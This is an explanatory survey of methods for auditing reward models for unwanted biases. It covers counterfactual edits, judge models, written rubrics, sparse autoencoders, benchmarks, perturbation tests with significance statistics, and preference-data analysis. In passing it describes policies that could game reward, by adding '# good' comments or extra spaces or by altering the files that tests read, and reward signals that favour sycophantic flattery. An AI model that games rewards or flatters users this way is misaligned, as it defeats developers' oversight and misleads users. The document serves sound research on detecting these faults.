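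To see what the search misses, the researchers planted biases using three attributes that simple pattern-matching can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used one reward model to simulate both the reward model being audited and the judge. For responses with the planted attribute, they raised the score when simulating the audited model and lowered it when simulating the judge. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that might affect them. Then they checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

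The search found the planted biases even when noise almost hid them in the scores. If the scores hardly reveal an attribute, the language model's proposals must come from something else, most likely its prior knowledge of chatbots' habits. The researchers concede that the proposals are not strictly the attributes that separate high from low scores. Headers, lists and cheerful openings are among the best-known quirks of reward models, so testing with them shows only that the search can find what people have already complained about. A harder and more useful test would plant an odder bias, such as a preference for responses that mention pigeons.

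The language model did best when many responses had the attribute and many did not, and much worse when nearly all or almost none did. It would probably never propose a word that appears once in 1,000 responses, like the hypothetical goblin of the previous section. The estimates are also imprecise because each point rests on ten trials, and 5 successes out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. The test covers only the proposal stage, and the filters that follow could discard a correct proposal on the evidence of 16 prompts.

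Wang and colleagues accept most of this. They say that finding biases in only 7 of 20 topics suggests they haven't exhausted the search space, but they take the recall test as a sign that the method hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That seems fair for familiar biases that appear in many responses. They expect better language models to improve the search even if the method stays the same, and they suggest letting the auditing model act as an agent that designs its own follow-up tests.

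All these results come from Skywork's family of reward models. There is little reason to think that other families lack such faults, and Fein and colleagues found preferences for the "styles" of particular language models in the reward models they tested. But results from one family can't show whether this search would find another family's faults as easily.

A search can find a bias without naming it. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model as its own adversary to find its failures without a hand-prepared list of attributes, with the aim of making the model more robust. Developers can retrain on failures they haven't named, but a named attribute is easier to discuss and to test for in the next version.

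### Did the edit change only one thing?

Every value of $R(A)$ depends on the rewriting. Wang and colleagues checked the rewriting in several ways, and most of the results look excellent. For 16 of the 17 attributes, at least 91% of the rewritten responses had the attribute. GPT-5 mini rated pairs from each rewriter on a ten-point scale for how minimal the change was, and over 95% scored 9 or 10. In another check, a language model guessed the attribute from a sample of pairs, and its guess essentially matched the real one 93% of the time.

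The rewards themselves are less reassuring. If all three rewriters had changed only the attribute, their edits of the same response should have moved the score by similar amounts. The correlation between any two of them was only about 0.5. For long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas, the average effect was 6.37 points with one rewriter, 0.27 with another and 0.99 with the third. Longer bullets usually contain more material, so the first rewriter may have been adding ideas along with length. (GPT-5 mini, which graded the edits, was also one of the rewriters, and a grader can easily miss the kind of change it tends to make itself.)

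In the published examples, many of the original responses are curt refusals from small models, such as "I can't help with that." The rewritten version adds a sentence suggesting a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. This also makes a four- or five-word refusal kinder and unavoidably longer. The effect of about 2.8 points may come from the suggestion, or from adding any second sentence that makes a bare refusal less abrupt. Adding an unrelated polite sentence to the same refusals would help separate these explanations.

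A smaller error occurs when the original response already has the attribute. In the conspiracy topic, a third of the original responses already praised vigilance, so both versions in those pairs had the attribute, and the measured effect is probably too small.

The researchers reply that they used several rewriters and kept only effects on which the rewriters agreed. This protects against one model's peculiarities, but not against changes that every rewriter makes, such as lengthening a refusal or correcting clumsy grammar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by rewriting twice. It compares the edited response with a second edit that removes the attribute again, instead of with the original. Because both versions have been through a language model, any general polish it adds largely cancels out. The method requires an extra rewrite for each pair, and it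 cannot remove changes that the attribute itself brings, such as the length of an added sentence.

Triple spaces have almost none of these problems. Adding them requires no new words, the three rewriters produced nearly identical distributions of score changes, and anyone can check the edit by eye. The more an attribute concerns meaning rather than form, the more cautiously its $R(A)$ should be interpreted.

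### Is the judge any better than the reward model?

The search relies on the judge to determine what counts as a fault. If the judge and the reward model both favor padded answers, then $J(A)$ is above 0.5 for padding and the search discards it. If the judge unreasonably penalizes something, the search reports a bias that isn't there. Strictly speaking, the method finds disagreements between two models. Wang and colleagues point out that the same set-up would work for any two models, even if neither is strictly better.

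A judge model could realistically share the reward model's biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes two well-known weaknesses of judge models: they prefer the response they see first, and they prefer long answers regardless of whether they are correct. Reward models often prefer long answers too. The paper also tests judges for undue deference to authority, confidence and formatting. Deference to authority would be a problem for an audit that relies on a judge to object to invented quotations from officials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to them in more than 80% of pairs, so its judgement on this attribute was sound.

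Researchers have begun to search judges for unnamed biases too. *BiasScope* (2026) presents an automated search that, like Wang's, uses language models to discover and then validate biases. The researchers used the results to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which even powerful models have high error rates. Because the benchmark was designed to be difficult, those rates are better evidence of how judges can fail than of how often they do in ordinary use. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected three language models' verdicts on over 27,000 pairs of responses from human preference datasets and compared what drove those verdicts with what drove the human choices. An auditor could use this kind of comparison to pick a judge, or at least to learn which of a judge's verdicts to distrust.

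The judge's own preferences may have affected Wang and colleagues' results. For 11 of the 17 attributes, the judge, Claude Sonnet, gave its highest win rate to edits by Claude Haiku 4.5, which comes from the same company. With three rewriters, chance alone would give about six. For four attributes, only Haiku's edits had a win rate above 0.5. For example, the judge preferred Haiku's versions with encouragement to gather evidence 55% of the time, against 32% and 11% for the other rewriters' versions. Claude Sonnet may favour text by a related model, or Haiku may have made less damaging edits.

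*The Judge Can Debias Itself* also explores warning a judge about a specific bias, but this requires someone to have named the bias first. Having the judge criticise and revise its own verdict avoids that requirement, although a judge that favours long answers may favour them again on a second reading. Another option is a panel of judges from different companies. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) cites work on using such panels to reduce biases specific to individual judges. Panels help less with biases that all current language models share, and many of these models learned from similar text.

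People can settle the matter for a short list. Testing ten biases with 50 pairs each would take 500 human comparisons, which is much less work than collecting preference data. Wang and colleagues did a lighter version of this when they filtered their final results by hand, but the people who built the search were then also deciding which of its findings looked like successes. The manual filter also means that the method isn't yet fully automatic, and a developer who skipped it would get a longer list with more false alarms.

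### Turning a reward model into a written rubric

OpenAI has tried to describe all of a reward model's preferences instead of searching for one fault at a time. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which trains a language model to write human-readable rubrics that make a judge model choose the same responses as the reward model.

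Training repeats a cycle. The rubric-writing model produces a set of candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme. A judge model with fixed parameters applies each rubric to pairs of responses, and software measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-matching rubrics more likely, and the next prompt to the rubric-writing model includes lessons from the last attempts. The quantity to minimise is

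$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

The penalty compares probabilities, not just choices. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 90% chance of winning and the judge gives it 60%. They agree on the winner, but the penalty is 0.23. If the reward model gives 55% and the judge 45%, they disagree on the winner, but the penalty is only 0.02. A rubric therefore reduces the penalty most by explaining the reward model's strongest preferences, which also affect training most.

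Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of a general population similar to ChatGPT's users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the first model puts relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy, and rates usable content highly "even if minor inaccuracies". It also indicates that the model prefers answers that confirm the user's premise in a confident tone, and may penalise caution. The experts' model produced a very different rubric, which penalises invented specifics, false claims to have used a tool, and menus of extra options, and favours refusals of under 60 words.

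The researchers connect the first rubric with the GPT-4o incident and warn that optimising for such signals could amplify flattery. This is a rare case in which a developer's audit of its own reward model, without a list of suspected biases, found a fault that had already reached users. However, the audit came almost a year after the incident, and the researchers knew about sycophancy when they read the rubric. They also acknowledge that the two populations saw different prompts and responses, so some of the contrast between them may reflect the material rather than the people.

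A third reward model scored the visual design of web pages. Its rubric put content, layout and typography above usability, and in one example the model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons didn't work. A developer can respond by adding a separate check that the page functions.

On held-out pairs from the general population, rubrics trained on the reward model's scores reached about 76% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Rubrics trained on users' choices reached about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisy and the reward model averages out much of the noise. So the rubric captures a good part of what the reward model does, but it gets about one pair in four wrong. A strange preference, such as one for triple spaces, could easily be behind some of those errors, since the rubric's eight broad categories leave little room for it.

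Agreement can also come from the judge's own standards for a good answer, especially when the rubric's criteria are vague. As training went on, the experts' rubrics dropped most of their explicit caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, and accuracy rose. Part of this gain may come from the judge relying more on its own standards. Sodhi and colleagues don't report the same judge's accuracy without a rubric, which would show how much the written criteria contribute.

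ARGO also does not test whether a criterion causes the reward model's choices. If confident answers also tend to be more complete, a rubric that rewards confidence will match the reward model even if completeness is what raises the score. A developer could combine the two methods by taking each line of an ARGO rubric, editing responses to add or remove that attribute, and measuring $R(A)$ as Wang and colleagues do. The rubrics would supply candidates drawn from the reward model's behaviour on real comparisons, which the synthetic prompts lack, and the edits would show which candidates change the score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) already combines written explanations with a counterfactual filter, mainly to prepare for repairs.

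Sodhi and colleagues list two further limits. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which is too coarse if people want different things from, say, a sales report and a legal document. Nobody has yet shown that deleting an unwanted line from a rubric and then training a policy on the edited version removes the behaviour without causing new problems.

### Looking inside the reward model

Both of these methods treat the reward model as a black box. A developer who has its parameters can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to a score. Individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary:

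$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$, while TopK (one of several ways to enforce sparsity) sets all but the $K$ largest entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as swearing or an apology. An auditor can then check which features raise the score without guessing them in advance.

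Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) tried this on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of its layers. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they used a fast approximation to choose the 300 that seemed to matter most, then removed those one at a time and recorded the change in score.

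Several of the features were clearly undesirable. The reward model penalised web addresses so heavily that it scored a response containing one below an irrelevant fact about Paris. It also penalised "I don't know", and removing that feature from one response raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. A reader traced the penalty for web addresses to the preference data, where only the rejected response contained a secure web address in 940 pairs, and only the preferred response did in 199.

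But removing the features almost never accounted for the whole effect. In the example with apologies, removing three related features lowered the score but left much of the advantage. Some features, including one for famous names, looked important, but the researchers could not reproduce any effect by editing prompts. Autoencoders worked badly on later layers, close to where the model produces the score. The reward model was also weak, and a commenter on the post said they would be very surprised to find the same problems in ChatGPT's reward model.

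In the discussion below the post, another reader asked whether the method was better than looking at high-scoring responses, noticing a pattern and testing it by hand, which the reader believed was already common practice at AI companies. Riggs thought the current method was unlikely to find spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis, and saw more promise in using it to check a hypothesis someone already has. For example, an edit meant to shorten a response may also delete its final full stop, and an auditor could see from the features that the edit changed two things that affect the score. This would help with the weakest part of Wang and colleagues' method, but only for reward models whose parameters the auditor can access.

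Later work has built the features into the reward model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, take a Llama 3 model, cut it off halfway, attach an autoencoder and compute the score as a weighted sum of its features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i.$$

The features then account for the whole score, at least arithmetically. A developer who finds a feature for an unwanted attribute can lower its weight $w_i$ without changing the score of any response in which the feature is inactive. Zhang and colleagues did this with a group of safety features, and the scores shifted on the target data but hardly changed elsewhere. They also say that the design outperforms conventional reward models.

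Such a sum is still hard to interpret. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o writes the feature descriptions, which can be vague. For example, the description of one feature with a positive weight covers scientific calculations, programming, and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme". An auditor checking whether the reward model favours unnecessary jargon would learn little from that. The approach also requires developers to adopt a new kind of reward model, so it doesn't help them audit one already in use.

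Other researchers have used features for narrower purposes. *SAFER* (2025) compares the features active in chosen and rejected responses from safety-related preference data and keeps those rated most relevant to safety. It then tests these features by using them to poison or clean the data. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a lightweight preference model from features of an existing language model. For questions about truthfulness, four of its ten most prominent features directly concern whether a statement is correct. Another responds to joking and pranks, which could be a reasonable clue or an accident of the dataset.

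Features may be most useful for preference data, where there is no reward model to inspect. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of extracting concepts from numerical representations of response pairs. Sparse autoencoders gave substantially more interpretable concepts than the alternatives and predicted the judges' decisions about as well. A developer could run this analysis before training a reward model.

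For reward models, asking a language model to propose biases has worked better so far than searching for features. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable features that raised the score, but found their first experiments less fruitful than their search with written hypotheses. They still consider the approach viable. Unlike their hypothesis search or ARGO, the feature search could find a bias that no language model would think to propose, because a feature can exist for it anyway.

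## How can a reward model be tested for weaknesses already known?

Developers can use fixed tests to check a reward model for known faults, such as a preference for long answers, without the slow search needed to find unknown biases. The most common fixed tests are accuracy benchmarks such as RewardBench 2.

### Accuracy benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark of this kind, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. Top reward models now score the chosen response higher in at least 95% of its items, so the benchmark can barely distinguish them. A high score may even be misleading, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with results after RLHF.

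Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of the 50% it gives with pairs. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth group, called Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". To do well on Ties, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and its scores for the right answers must differ by no more than the gap between right and wrong answers.

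The highest-scoring model on the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%. Its scores range from 98.4% for staying on topic to 66.3% for following precise instructions, where it picks a response that breaks the instruction about one time in three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge model, averages 79.5%. These figures date from 2025, and newer models may score higher. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

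*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how reward models handle small errors and the influence of style. For most items, GPT-4o writes both the right and the wrong response, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each response appears in three styles: a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. These are divided into easy, normal and hard, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), which still uses the benchmark. In the three hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

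In 2024, the best reward models averaged about 70% on RM-Bench, but a leading model, Skywork-Reward, scored only 46.6% when style favoured the wrong response, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The average also includes comparisons in which style favours the right response, so a preference for elaborate answers lowers the score on some comparisons and raises it on others.

### What accuracy leaves out

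Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Schrödinger's cat, which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. An accuracy benchmark gives full credit for this, although under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 0.01 predicts that annotators would choose the correct sentence barely more than half the time. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, so the extra words raised the score more than the error lowered it.

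Benchmark items may also contain accidental clues. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in every mathematics item of the original RewardBench, the right response puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could pass by learning to prefer boxed answers. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%.

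This swap is a perturbation test, which changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict and checks whether the verdict changes. Wu and colleagues applied 28 such changes to RewardBench items. Some use a fixed template, such as wrapping the prompt and both responses in ten quotation marks or appending a random web address. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, paraphrases and speech recognition mistakes. A few apply to only one subject. One of these, for Python, adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the working program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

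The researchers mainly checked whether the right response still ranked first, because the scores themselves may change for good reason. For example, adding ten quotation marks to both answers may lower their scores, but it should not change which one ranks higher. All 11 reward models tested, including GPT-4o used as a reward model, lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. Among the seven that output a score directly, the leader on RewardBench lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

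Some of these failures matter more than others, and for different reasons. Sensitivity to typing errors matters because real users make them often. Few programmers would label every line of a broken program "# good", but if such comments raise the score, a policy in training could learn to add them.

The 28 changes can also guide a repair. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty for giving a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ different scores:

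$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $s$ is the score in the training data and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On chat items, the average loss of accuracy under the changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, and the improvement extended well beyond paraphrases. But accuracy on the unaltered items also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. Stability is only worth having alongside accuracy, since a reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly stable and useless.

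### Measuring a loss of confidence

Counting changed rankings misses any damage that doesn't reverse the order of the responses. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) therefore measures the reward model's confidence in its preferences. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this confidence, $M$, is the model's Bradley–Terry probability that $y_w$ is better than $y_l$.

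The software computes $M$ for the original item and $M'$ for the altered one, then takes the paired difference $\Delta M = M - M'$. A positive difference means that the change lowered the reward model's confidence in the right answer. Suppose the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5. The right response still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged, but confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.62.

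Comparing each item with its own altered version removes the variation between easy and difficult prompts. Zang and colleagues then summarise the differences as an effect size, the mean divided by the standard deviation:

$$\hat e=\frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta M)}.$$

If eight pairs have differences of 0.10, 0.05, 0.12, −0.02, 0.08, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.01, the mean difference is 0.055 and the standard deviation is about 0.047, so the effect size is about 1.17.

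The effect size measures how consistent a loss is, but not how large it is in absolute terms. If every item lost about 0.01 of confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size would be 2, although hardly any rankings would change. A developer deciding whether a loss matters should also look at the mean loss.

### Could the loss be chance?

Eight random differences won't average exactly zero even if a perturbation has no systematic effect, so Zang and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether the observed loss is larger than chance would normally produce. If the original and altered versions are interchangeable, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test therefore keeps the sizes of the differences, flips their signs in every combination, and counts how many combinations give a loss at least as large as the observed one.

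Eight differences have $2^8 = 256$ sign patterns. The test ranks them by the statistic $t=\hat e\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, but since the sizes stay fixed, ranking by the sum gives the same order. The real sum is 0.44. Only three patterns reach it:

- all eight differences positive, with a sum of 0.48
- only 0.01 negative, with a sum of 0.46
- only 0.02 negative, which is the observed pattern, with a sum of 0.44

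The p-value is therefore 3/256, or about 0.012. Losses this strong would arise by chance about once in 85 tries.

With hundreds of pairs, nobody can list every pattern, so the software draws $B$ patterns at random and counts the number $c$ that match or beat the real one. The p-value is then

$$\hat p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

Adding one to each count includes the observed pattern and prevents a p-value of zero. Without this correction, a test with 100 random patterns and a threshold of 0.05 would raise false alarms about 5.9% of the time instead of 5%. Zang and colleagues chose this random-pattern test over a t-test because the differences often failed a check for the normal distribution that a t-test assumes.

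### Why ten tests need a correction

An auditor who tries ten harmless perturbations and accepts any p-value below 0.05 has a 40% chance ($1-0.95^{10}$) of reporting at least one fault that isn't there, if the tests are independent. Auditing 26 flawless models this way would produce about 13 false findings.

With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction, which Wang and colleagues used for their 17 finalists, would require a p-value below 0.005 for a result to count as significant, so the example above, at 0.012, would fail. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which is often stricter than a developer needs if someone will investigate each finding anyway.

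The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with rising thresholds, which for ten tests at the 5% level are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. It reports the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, along with every smaller one. For example, if 0.012 is the third smallest of the ten p-values, it passes, and so do the two before it. If it is the smallest, it passes only if a later p-value is at or below its own threshold.

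Zang and colleagues use a group-aware version, because faults may be more common among response-side changes than prompt-side ones. Each test $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that its perturbation has no effect. For $L$ tests, the procedure finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ tests satisfy

$$\hat p_i\le\frac{\alpha k}{L\,w_i},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted share of false findings, here 0.05. A low weight makes a finding easier to report. With $w_i = 0.4$, the threshold at $k=1$ rises from 0.005 to 0.0125, so the example's 0.012 would pass even if it were the only finding. The gain depends on estimating the weights well, which is hard when each group has only five tests.

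### An audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues applied ten perturbations to the items in RM-Bench and audited 26 reward models, including general language models used as judges. Five perturbations alter the prompt and five alter the responses. On the chat items, of which RM-Bench has 129, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had these results:

| Change | Applied to | Effect size | Significance |
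|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 0.067 | Not significant |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 0.143 | Not significant |
| Random username added | Prompt | 0.188 | p < 0.05 |
| Random web link added | Prompt | 0.255 | p < 0.01 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 0.271 | p < 0.001 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Responses | −0.382 | No loss |
| Markdown structure | Responses | −0.489 | No loss |
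| Synonyms | Responses | 0.449 | p < 0.001 |
| Translation | Responses | 0.549 | p < 0.001 |
| Translation with added detail and structure | Responses | 0.171 | p < 0.05 |

The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 lost confidence under six of the ten changes. A rough calculation from the effect sizes suggests that all six drops would remain significant after a standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction with 129 pairs. The drops are hard to justify for three of the changes (a meaningless username, an irrelevant link and a few typing errors) because these leave the user's question intact.

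Its two negative effect sizes mean that the model became more confident in the right answer when both responses were longer or had Markdown structure. The test flags only losses, not gains like these. Zang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an unexpected improvement isn't a risk that needs fixing. Still, the shift from Markdown was almost as large as the one from translation. A developer who wants verdicts that don't depend on formatting would need a two-sided test, which flags large changes in either direction.

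Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both prompt-side and response-side changes. The significance marks in their table give a lower count: 15 models have a significant loss on both sides, seven only on the response side, and four on neither. Translation and synonym replacement did the most damage, causing significant losses in 22 and 20 models respectively.

Most reward models were fairly stable on mathematics and code items but much less stable on chat and safety. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with significant losses under five changes in mathematics and four in code. In a separate comparison on chat, the same changes exposed more weaknesses when the researchers applied them to items from the original RewardBench, so whether a model passes depends on the items as well as the changes.

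A reward model can pass all ten tests and still be unreliable. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant loss on the chat items, but Wu and colleagues give an example in which it reverses its preference when a few words change but the meaning doesn't. An average over many items can stay steady while individual preferences flip. This model also scores nearly nine points lower on RewardBench 2 than the one in the table, so a developer choosing between them would have to weigh stability against accuracy.

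Accuracy and confidence can respond quite differently to the same perturbation. Zang and colleagues compared their audit results with the change in accuracy for each perturbation and subject, and found rank correlations from −0.50 to 0.67, many of them close to zero. They also trained policies against ten of the reward models to see which measure better predicted the outcome.

### Did the changes preserve the meaning?

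A reward model's failure on responses altered by synonyms or translation counts as a fault only if the altered responses still mean the same thing. Zang and colleagues first describe the results of their response-side changes as "semantically equivalent but stylistically divergent", but when reporting their findings they write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core of the response". Their conference slides also list "semantic and structural alterations" as the main failures.

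The two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions about a reward model that loses confidence after the change. If the meaning is unchanged, the loss is a fault, because the model is reacting to wording. But if the change has made the right response worse or the wrong one better, the model should lose confidence, and the test would penalise it for responding correctly.

The paper's examples show how this can happen. One original response calls the Danish dish flæskesteg "roast beef" and then explains how to make it from pork belly. The synonym version mentions only pork belly. RM-Bench's wrong chat responses contain planted factual errors, and "beef" looks like one of them. If so, the rewrite removed the error that made the response wrong. In another example, the original response correctly gives the 23rd as a Tuesday in a month that begins on a Monday, but the longer version gives it as a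 Wednesday.

Zang and colleagues don't report how often the rewriting changed the substance of a response, so nobody can tell how much of the damage from synonyms reflects real faults in the reward model. This problem is especially likely in RM-Bench because many of its right and wrong responses differ by only a word or two. Translation is probably safer than free rewriting, although it can also blur a small distinction. The results from changing the prompts are stronger evidence, because adding a username or a link to a prompt can't turn a wrong response into a right one.

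Before running the audit, a developer can catch some of the alterations that change an answer's meaning or correctness. For mathematics and code, software can recheck the altered answers and discard any pair in which the right answer has become wrong or the wrong one right. For chat, people can read a sample. Wu and colleagues checked small samples by hand and, for some changes, required the altered text to stay close to the original on an automatic measure of similarity. They concede that paraphrasing still doesn't strictly guarantee the same meaning.

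### Running the same tests on every version

Software engineers keep a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that they rerun after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. Reward model developers can do the same by storing the items, their altered versions and the previous model's results, and running the same tests on each new model. Because the old and new models score the same items, the developer can also compare them with the sign-flip test, which makes it easier to separate a real decline from noise.

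A suite of tests for known weaknesses can show when one gets worse after a change to the preference data or the base model. For example, it can show that a new version handles typing errors badly, is less accurate in another language, or has begun to favour the longer of two answers. It can also show whether fixing one weakness has made another worse. What it catches depends partly on how each test is designed.

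Most of the perturbation tests above change both responses in the same way, which hides any bonus that the reward model gives to the change itself. Suppose triple spaces add 1.2 points to any response. If both responses have triple spaces, the gap between their scores is

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+1.2\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+1.2\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

If adding spaces to both responses earns each the same bonus, the reward model's confidence doesn't change and it passes the test, although a policy could still raise its reward by adding spaces. To detect whether an attribute itself earns reward, a test has to change only one of the two responses, as RM-Bench does with style and Wang and colleagues do with counterfactual pairs. Changing both is still useful for testing whether the reward model can tell right from wrong despite the change.

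The number of pairs limits how small an effect the suite can detect. With 129 pairs and no correction for multiple tests, a one-sided test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.22. For the same chance of detecting an effect size of 0.1, the suite would need about 620 pairs. A result that isn't significant may mean that the suite was too small.

Fixed items also become less informative with use. If developers repeatedly choose the reward model that does best on the same public items, scores will rise partly because the chosen models suit those items. Leading models on the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, though the newer items are also harder by design. Developers can keep some items private and write new ones for the same attributes, but they must then run the old and new items side by side for a while to tell a change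 in the reward model from a change in the test.

New items for the same attributes still won't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. None of the ten perturbations puts triple spaces between words in the response. The closest one adds spaces around punctuation in the prompt, and its effect on Skywork's model wasn't significant. Now that the triple-space bias is known, a developer could easily add a test for it to the suite by editing one response in each pair and testing each topic separately.

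## Can training data, graders and training environments be checked the same way?

Developers need other methods to check training data, graders and training environments, although the goal is still to find anything besides good work that earns a reward. An auditor can test a reward model by submitting a response and reading the score, but this doesn't work for preference data, which only records choices that people have already made. A test suite can be run on new responses, but it usually returns only pass or fail, and in a training environment the policy may be able to change the files that the tests read.

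### What annotators actually chose

The typical fault in preference data is a pattern in annotators' choices that the developer didn't want. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) search for such patterns without specifying in advance what to look for. They turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

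GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a few words, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't correlate significantly with its values. A logistic regression then estimates how the feature affects annotators' choices:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

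where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for the pair and $\ell$ is the difference in length. Including $\ell$ keeps a general preference for long answers from looking like a preference for whatever long answers tend to contain.

One of the most worrying results across seven datasets came from Chatbot Arena, where users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Responses that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were correct answers to toxic requests, and the winning responses often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix preference datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory choices.

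A 31-point gap means refusals win roughly 35% of comparisons with other answers, which corresponds to a difference of 0.64 in Bradley–Terry score. If the gap were the same for every prompt, training to the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would divide the odds of refusing by about 600.

The features also identify the pairs responsible. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety items in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same. Guessing would give 25%. The swap removed only part of the fault, since the model still got more than half of the safety items wrong.

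A description in words can mislead if nobody reads the examples behind it. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. The pairs suggest that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability in answers where the subject is relevant.

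Movva and colleagues can't tell which features cause annotators' choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. Where annotators had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. On average, using the features to predict choices gave about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. The remaining third could easily include rare faults, since the method used only 32 features per dataset. The embeddings also leave out the prompt, because including it didn't improve predictions. The method is therefore probably weak at finding faults that depend on the prompt, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

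### Tired or distressed annotators

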